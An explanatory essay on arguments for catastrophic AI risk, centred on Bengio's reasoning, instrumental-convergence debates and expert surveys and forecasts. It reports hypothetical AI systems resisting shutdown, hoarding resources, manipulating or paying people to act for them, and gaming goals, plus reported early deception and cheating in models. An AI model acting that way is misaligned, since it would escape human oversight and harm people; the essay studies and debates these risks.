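# Arguments for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously: expert timelines, digital advantages over biology, and the role of human intermediaries

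## Five reasons for concern, and what each one claims

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Computer scientists disagree about how likely this is and whether it deserves attention alongside the harms AI already causes. The debate is older than chatbots, but it reached governments and front pages in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

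Yoshua Bengio was one of the best-known researchers to change his mind in those months. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. On 24 June 2023 he published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on his website, a dialogue in which he answers 23 objections from a sceptic. He says at the start that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry.

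Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio thought that superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away. In the FAQ he cuts this to 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2028 to 2043, and gives the new range as a 95% confidence interval. The estimate is his own judgement rather than the output of a model. He based it on how quickly language models had improved through scale alone and on what he knew of research into their remaining weakness, deliberate reasoning. Elsewhere in the FAQ he says that superhuman AI could still be decades away, and that he hopes it is. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee a month later, he reported that Hinton and LeCun had also moved to a plausible timeframe of a few years to a couple of decades. If he reported LeCun's view correctly, LeCun's later quarrel with Hinton did not begin over timelines.

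### The terms

Bengio calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, though not necessarily all of them. He calls it superdangerous if it is superhuman and would seriously threaten humanity if it pursued a goal with catastrophic consequences. Theekevant skills include strategic reasoning, manipulation, hacking and inventing new technologies. The term describes what a system could do, so a superdangerous system may have no harmful goal. Bengio counts both the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic. Because this definition includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, his concerns are hard to compare directly with survey figures about extinction.

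A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, of which there can be trillions, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the system. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or email. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly goals direct its behaviour, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but have no affordances. A chatbot is easy to turn into an agent. In 2023, a program called Auto-GPT did this by prompting ChatGPT for the next step and then acting on its answers.

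### The five reasons

Bengio's first reason for concern is a forecast that superhuman capabilities could arrive within a few years, though they could also take decades. He says many experts agree on this. Surveys and forecasting panels can establish what informed people expect, but not when these capabilities will arrive. Measuring what AI systems can do each year helps to judge whether those expectations are right.

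The claim that digital machines have advantages over brains is an engineering claim, and it is easier to check than the others. Computers that learn in parallel can exchange trillions of weights, while people pass on a few bits per second through language. Bengio credits Hinton with this comparison. The relevant evidence includes the bandwidth of machines and brains, how easily each can be copied, and how much energy and data each needs to learn. Some of those comparisons may favour brains.

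Bengio also holds that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention, because the loss would be so large. This is a value judgement about how to act under uncertainty, so no experiment can settle it. Evidence can only change the probability used in the judgement, and Bengio suggests calculating that probability from four simpler ones. His sceptic objects that scenarios so distant and vague should count for almost nothing. Bengio replies that "uncertain" doesn't mean "unlikely". A scenario can be plausible in outline while its details remain unknown, and in that case it makes sense to work on the details.

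Another argument is that an AI system could be catastrophically dangerous without a body and without surpassing people at everything, provided that it can manipulate or pay people to act for it. Bengio calls such people its "acting arms". A system that talks with millions of users needs to convince only a tiny fraction of them, and organised criminals might do well-paid work without learning that the client is a machine. He expects this dependence to be temporary, because a system could have people build robots and then manage without human intermediaries, who might refuse orders. He made much the same case in a September 2026 AFP interview, which The Straits Times carried as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Relevant evidence includes experiments on persuasion, cases in which people have taken instructions or money from an AI, and ordinary experience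 of organisations, whose leaders can do their whole job remotely.

The last reason concerns priorities. Bengio places catastrophe on a spectrum with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the concentration of wealth and power, and he wants investment and oversight to address all of them together. Some critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from people who are suffering now. Bengio replies with a comparison to climate change, where droughts today are no reason to ignore rising seas later. He also argues that audits, testing and regulation help with both present and future harms. Researchers can check parts of this argument, such as whether rules written for one kind of harm also cover the other, or whether public attention to extinction reduces attention to bias. How to divide a limited budget between present and future harms is a political choice.

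### Two routes to harm

Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to cause. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post from May 2023, Bengio treats this as the simplest route to disaster. Once a recipe for a dangerous autonomous system is widely available, one person or small group that wants to kill on a huge scale is enough. Such people already exist, driven by hatred, a cult or psychosis, but they mostly lack the means. Nuclear material is hard to get, but anyone can download software, and even people who can't program can use an AI that takes instructions in plain language. In 2023, someone set up an agent called Chaos-GPT as a joke and told it to destroy humanity. AI was not yet competent enough to do serious damage, but Bengio asks what the same instruction would do in five or ten years.

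Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended. It can arise because the stated goal leaves something out, which specialists call misspecification. Bengio compares this to a contract, which can't list every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. Misalignment can also arise through misgeneralisation, when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new surroundings. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) collects small examples of both in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a setting with plenty of keys, it hoarded them and ignored the chests.

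Bengio's large-scale example is a system that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce the human population. Thorstad argues that no known case is nearly as severe as the catastrophic story requires, and that many cases involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, by no means the best model available, to imagine itself as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right moral reasons. This is fair evidence that language models grasp what people mean, but weaker evidence about what an agent does when it has tools and a target to hit. Bengio had already pointed out in the FAQ that a system may understand what people want without doing it.

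The two routes can also combine. Someone might deliberately give an AI a survival goal, perhaps because they would welcome machines as humanity's successors, or just because they want a more lifelike companion. People might then be unable to control the results, even though a person chose the goal.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that efficient goal-directed systems would tend to share several instrumental goals whatever their main goal was, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists Omohundro's four: becoming more efficient, protecting the current goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A system that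 is switched off can't make progress on curing cancer, winning at chess or any other goal, and a system with more money, computing power or knowledge has more ways to achieve nearly any goal. Such systems would therefore tend to avoid shutdown even if nobody programmed them to fear death. Bengio uses this argument to answer his sceptic's proposal to simply unplug a dangerous AI.

Thorstad objects that the argument conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026)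 similarly objects that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, so whether the agent has reason overall to stay on depends on its other goals and how much weight each goal has.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the thesis mathematically in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. They take any assignment of rewards to states, rearrange those rewards in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each move. If one move leads to a copy of every option that a second move offers, plus others, at least as many arrangements favour the first move as the second. Shutdown leaves the agent only one option, so fewer arrangements tend to favour it than favour avoiding it.

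Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep in many different ways but from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there. So either the problem has an easy fix, or a count of shufflings is weak evidence of what a real agent would do. He thinks that training does not assign values by shuffling them. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but a decent person's helpfulness is not a matter of luck.

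These objections seriously weaken the claim that having any goals at all makes an AI dangerous. They don't settle whether particular training methods produce systems that resist shutdown, which needs to be tested by experiment. They also address only part of Bengio's argument, because a person can give an AI the goal of surviving. In 2024 he called this the simplest way for a superhuman AI to get such a goal.

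### How the reasons depend on each other

The forecast makes the case urgent, because laws and treaties take years. A future system would get its power from the advantages of digital machines and its reach from human intermediaries. The case depends on all three. If superhuman AI is a century away, the engineering claim is unaffected, but there is much less reason to act this year. If a system can't get people to act for it and can't break into anything, it may be harmless even if it is very clever.

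Together, these claims describe a system that could do enormous harm, but they don't imply that one will. A catastrophe would also require the system to have a harmful goal, through misuse or misalignment, and society's defences to fail. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio is explicit that he is arguing that such a system "could be built", not that it "will be built".

The speed of progress matters as well as the date, because it affects how well people can defend against rogue AI. The sceptic in the FAQ suggests that many safe AI systems could hold off a few rogue ones. Bengio partly agrees, but says somebody must first learn to build safe ones. He worries most that a single algorithmic improvement could put one system far ahead of the rest before anyone can adapt. He thinks human institutions have a better chance if progress is slow and even. The argument about priorities depends least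 on these questions, because better oversight would reduce present harms even if superhuman AI never came.

### Later versions, and the opposition

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio revisited the objections, this time grouping them by the kind of person who makes them. He put the burden of proof on people who see no danger, arguing that they need strong evidence because nobody has a method that demonstrably controls even current general-purpose systems. He also separated the technical problem of controlling an AI from the political problem of stopping companies and governments from abusing one. Finally, he lowered the threshold for danger further, arguing that a system that matched the best people only at AI research could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up everything else.

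The 2025 paper on superintelligent agents focuses on agency. In it, Bengio and colleagues argue that risk will probably rise steadily as particular skills improve, with no definite "AGI moment" (they use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI with intelligence comparable to people's). They propose building systems that explain the world without acting in it. Bengio had already sketched this idea in the FAQ, and he now pursues it through LawZero, a non-profit he founded that year. By December, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he had sorted the dangers into destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Early in 2026 he told Transformer, in its interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns, including early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models, had been "only theoretical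 until this year". The interview marked the launch of that year's International AI Safety Report, which he chairs.

His best-known opponent is Yann LeCun, a friend he has debated on the subject many times. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer criticism largely independent of LeCun's.

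## What AI researchers say about dates and dangers

Bengio says many experts agree that superhuman AI could arrive within a few years. One way to check this is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The team writes to a large number of people who recently published at leading AI venues and asks when machines will outperform humans and how good or bad the consequences might be.

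### Four rounds of the same survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds of a survey of AI researchers. In 2016 and 2022 the team invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778.

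AI Impacts gathered answers for a fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, so they predate nearly two years of rapid progress. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same final number. The dates and probabilities for 2024 come from Portfolio's article.

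| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means machines could do the same for every occupation. The 2016 risk figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, because the team hadn't yet written the question it used in later surveys. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and the later paper gives it as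 2060.

The dates need some explanation. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The team fits a smooth probability curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points and then averages the curves. If F₁(t) is the chance that the first respondent gives to HLMI by year t, and so on up to the Nth, the combined forecast is

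F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the published date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. A typical researcher need not believe in that date. If 51% of respondents were certain of 2030 and the rest were certain of 2100, the combined date would be 2030. Real answers vary a lot too. The 2023 forecast has a narrow confidence interval only because so many people answered, as Grace and colleagues point out.

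The 2023 round came four months after Bengio published his FAQ, so it makes a fair comparison. His 95% interval for superhuman AI was roughly 2028 to 2043. The researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, although HLMI is the more demanding milestone because it covers every task. Their combined forecast is therefore wider than his at both ends. It supports his claim that very capable systems might come within a few years, but not his confidence that they will come within twenty.

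The 50% date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between those last two. Grace and colleagues also asked in both years about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, and the expected dates for those moved earlier by one year on average. The larger shift for HLMI, a more distant milestone, may be reasonable, since a small change in the pace of progress adds up over decades, but it also suggests that the HLMI date depends partly on researchers' mood.

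### Two questions, 56 years apart

The two columns of dates in the 2024 round differ by 56 years, which is odd because the questions are so similar. One asks about every task and the other about every occupation. Both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible rather than what companies will adopt. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, or be close to it.

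Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point out some differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. A respondent who expects wars or economic collapse might therefore give a later date for automation, although it would take a lot of disruption to add half a century. The labour question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

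Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023 the team asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and asked others for the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Both groups were asked about the same technology, so the 17-year difference comes from the format of the question.

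Quoting a single date as the view of experts is therefore misleading. One newspaper could report that researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2042 and another could report 2098, both citing the same survey. Averaging the two dates would only hide the discrepancy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the dates too early.

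These problems affect some of the results less. AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical, so changes between rounds are more informative than the dates themselves, and both dates have moved earlier since 2022. The answers to the two questions also differ much less for the near future. In 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, while the 50% dates are 69 years apart. The 10% dates matter more to someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival.

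### The 10% figure

The most widely quoted result comes from AI Impacts' question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions of the question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

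The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 mean of 16.2% for the same question. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group near the middle raise their estimates. The mean is higher than the median in both years because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The change between rounds is better described as a modest rise in concern than as a doubling.

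The researchers' 10% estimate is for either human extinction or permanent disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive but with no say over their future. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace lists combining the two outcomes among the survey's main weaknesses. She can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and some written comments suggest that the share is low.

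Answers to the three versions of the question are also inconsistent. One version covers extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, another adds a limit of 100 years, and a third covers only cases where people can't control advanced AI. The third describes one way the disaster could happen, so it can't be more likely than the disaster from any cause. Yet its median estimate in 2023 was 10%, compared with 5% for the other two. Different random groups answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the result shows that mentioning a cause can raise people's estimates, and that wording alone can produce a difference of five percentage points.

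Many of the people who give these numbers are optimists. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers also disagree about the pace of AI development. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower, although 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

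Opinion may have moved since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. That is well above AI Impacts' 34%, but the questions differed, with one about stopping "frontier" development and the other about the best global pace. The comparison also depends on whom each survey reached.

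### Who answers and who doesn't

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, down from 15% in 2023. A low response rate distorts the results if people who answer have different opinions from people who don't. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that this was likely, because researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have bothered to open the survey. Some people also decline deliberately, as the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich did.

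Grace replies that a 10% response rate is about what one would expect. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts therefore got a normal response rate for a survey of that size, though the people who responded may still not be typical.

Grace also points out that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received about $50, which gave people without strong feelings a reason to take part. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. She calculates that even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5%.

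That calculation covers people who began the survey, and most of the non-respondents never did. For them, Grace's best evidence is a comparison within the sample. About 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. If such people had inflated the result, removing them should lower it. But the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". These respondents are unlikely to have filled in the survey because they were worried about the topic.

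This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 2023 median, but it can't rule out every kind of bias. Someone who finds predictions about AI silly may ignore an invitation about "the future of AI progress" without knowing that the survey covers risk. Grace knows of a few people who didn't take part because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents. She thinks even that share is too small to matter much. Her analysis also predates publication of the 2024 results, which had a lower response rate and a higher median.

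The biases she could measure were small or in the opposite direction. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. A representative sample might therefore be slightly more worried.

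At a Harvard University event on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience, who had chosen to attend, a version of AI Impacts' question. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The questions and populations differed in other ways, but a gap that large is a good reason for Grace to keep risk out of her invitations.

A bigger gap in the sample is researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems. AI Impacts finds respondents through their publications, and these companies publish less in the usual venues than they used to. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at these companies are probably underrepresented. This leaves out many of the people who know most about current systems, and people with a large financial stake in them.

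### Whether the questions lead people on

Other critics object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, and reported the common objection that such speculation distracts from present harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, add that asking such questions treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They say the format reveals little about how varied or uncertain opinions are and doesn't let people describe risk in their own terms. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

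Grace points out that half of respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before anyone mentioned extinction. She also defends the use of guesses. People used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. That would have been reassuring if true, but asking researchers showed that it wasn't. Governments have to make decisions that depend on the future anyway, and she would rather they used the acknowledged guesses of informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

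People may also write "5%" when they mean something much smaller. In a 2023 experiment, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Grace replies that someone who believes in a tiny risk and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that many respondents gave answers far above 5%, which can't all be confused attempts at a tiny number. She also doubts the result would hold up in further experiments. Even so, a difference that large is a good reason not to use the survey medians in a calculation as if they were measurements.

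Her strongest claim is that the result is robust because researchers gave similar answers to several versions of the question. But every version mentions extinction, so the similar answers don't rule out the complaint that mentioning it raises people's estimates. Testing that requires a survey in which researchers bring up the subject themselves.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey from University College London in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 researchers with AI papers on an online preprint archive and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, and only 3% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Respondents were positive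 on the whole, and about 87% thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues read the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in politics and the media. It does counter the idea that AI researchers are mainly afraid of extinction, but the figure depends on how the team defined its categories. They counted "alignment and control", which another 4% of answers mentioned, as a separate category, though someone worried about losing control of AI might see extinction as one possible result. Malicious use and concentration of power, which made up 3.9%, also appear in Bengio's account of how catastrophes could happen.

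The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also had a low response rate. They report 7.6%, while Grace reports 4%. Both figures are correct, because theirs counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and Grace's counts only those whose answers the team analysed. Grace also criticises them for excluding about 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts dropped 23% of its own responses in 2024, though it gave a good reason, which was that it had invited these people by mistake. Neither survey has a response rate high enough to settle what AI researchers in general believe.

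The two results are compatible. A doctor might put the chance of another terrible pandemic at 10% and still name staff shortages as their main worry. People asked for their biggest worry name whatever is most on their minds, which is rarely an unlikely or distant event. AI Impacts found the same order of concerns when it gave respondents a list of scenarios for the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers in both surveys worry more about misinformation than about rogue AI, but many of them also think the chance of a disaster is too high to ignore.

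O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, about 41%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. This group resembles the worried optimists in AI Impacts' data, and its views explain how advocates and critics can both find support in the same profession.

### Catastrophe with a lower threshold

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 international experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see other participants' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets people correct misunderstandings and hear arguments without having to defer to the most senior participant.

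The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, cyberattacks or weapons design, tied with competition between developers for the highest mean severity. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. With "pragmatic" precautions, five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, still exceeded 10%, and all 24 exceeded 5%.

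These figures include harms far short of extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 10%, though they sound more alarming, especially as they cover only five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, which is about one person in every 8,000, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, even if nobody died. Severe damage to democracy or privacy could count too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, so a 15% estimate could refer to a very expensive cyberattack rather than extinction.

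Combining the 18 risks into one probability would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies might lead to either. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues make no such claim. The study is most useful for comparing risks with each other, as its designers intended. They describe 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it.

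Press reports left out much of this detail. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years. It gave the thresholds for deaths and losses, but presented separate estimates for many risks as one estimate for AI as a whole, which it placed next to Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate for the death of everyone.

### Interviews about AI that does AI research

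Surveys don't allow follow-up questions, so Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI systems could improve AI, the improved systems could do so faster, and people would lose their chance to check the results. The interviewees' most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view.

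AI Impacts had asked a larger sample about part of this, a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, half of respondents gave the argument for such a loop a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was about an even chance. But the median probability of a dramatic increase in technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was only 20%, rising to 80% within thirty years. Researchers seem to find the general argument more convincing than the specific prediction of a sudden change.

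In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. People at the companies may know something about current systems that academics don't, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism about the product. Twenty-five interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The difference makes the shortage of company researchers in AI Impacts' survey more important, because including more of them could change the results.

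### Warnings from inside the laboratories

Several such people spoke publicly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that senior people expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post.

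Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models follow human values, backed him up. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But he said that current risks are low and that the danger lies in future systems without proper safeguards (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further on timing. He saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

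Hubinger's figure is a much stronger claim than the similar AI Impacts median, because he was talking about extinction within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment. Hinton used similar terms when he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

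Palisade Research, a non-profit, then released filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, gives their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. He stays there because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

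These people have seen unreleased systems, know how their employers test them and hear what colleagues say in private. Their statements are therefore good evidence that some people inside the companies seriously fear extinction, and Hubinger's agreement makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a lone dissenter. Inside knowledge is much less useful for estimating the probability of extinction. Working on a model can teach someone a great deal about its faults, but there are no past cases of superhuman systems from which to calculate how often they cause extinction. People with similar access give estimates from 10% to 50%, which suggests that access doesn't determine the estimate.

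A dozen volunteers also can't show how common the fear is. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published twelve when SMARTmania reported on them. Palisade notes that it approached people through its contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are overrepresented. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. People who work on safety usually chose the job because they already thought the danger was real, so their concern doesn't come only from their expertise.

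Financial interest is harder to judge because it can bias researchers either way. A warning that a product may become powerful enough to end humanity can also advertise it, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade series to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But staff also have reasons to play down risks that might bring regulation or cost them their jobs. Coxon's resignation and Irving's view that companies could stop unilaterally are hard to explain as marketing. They make it more likely that the two men mean what they say, though they could still be wrong.

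An outside group could fairly easily test Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe. It could send an anonymous survey to a random sample of staff at each company, including engineers and managers who don't work on safety. The survey would have separate questions for extinction and disempowerment, with a date for each. The companies would have to supply the staff lists.

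## What forecasting panels and tournaments predict

AI Impacts asks researchers for probabilities, but nobody later scores their accuracy. Forecasting panels and tournaments try to add that check. Their organisers question the same people repeatedly, ask for written reasons, and mix questions about 2100 with questions whose answers can be checked within a year or two. They also recruit superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, and compare their answers with those of specialists.

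A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the probability someone gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until then, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. Organisers can instead reward people for predicting what the other participants will say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked well for forecasts about Covid-19 policies, but it also rewards people for repeating a mistake that most participants make.

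### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, argued with each other in writing, and could earn money by persuading others. The term "superforecaster" comes from the long study of forecasting by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) lists the figures for all causes.

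| Median chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | about 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that opinions also varied widely within each group. The middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

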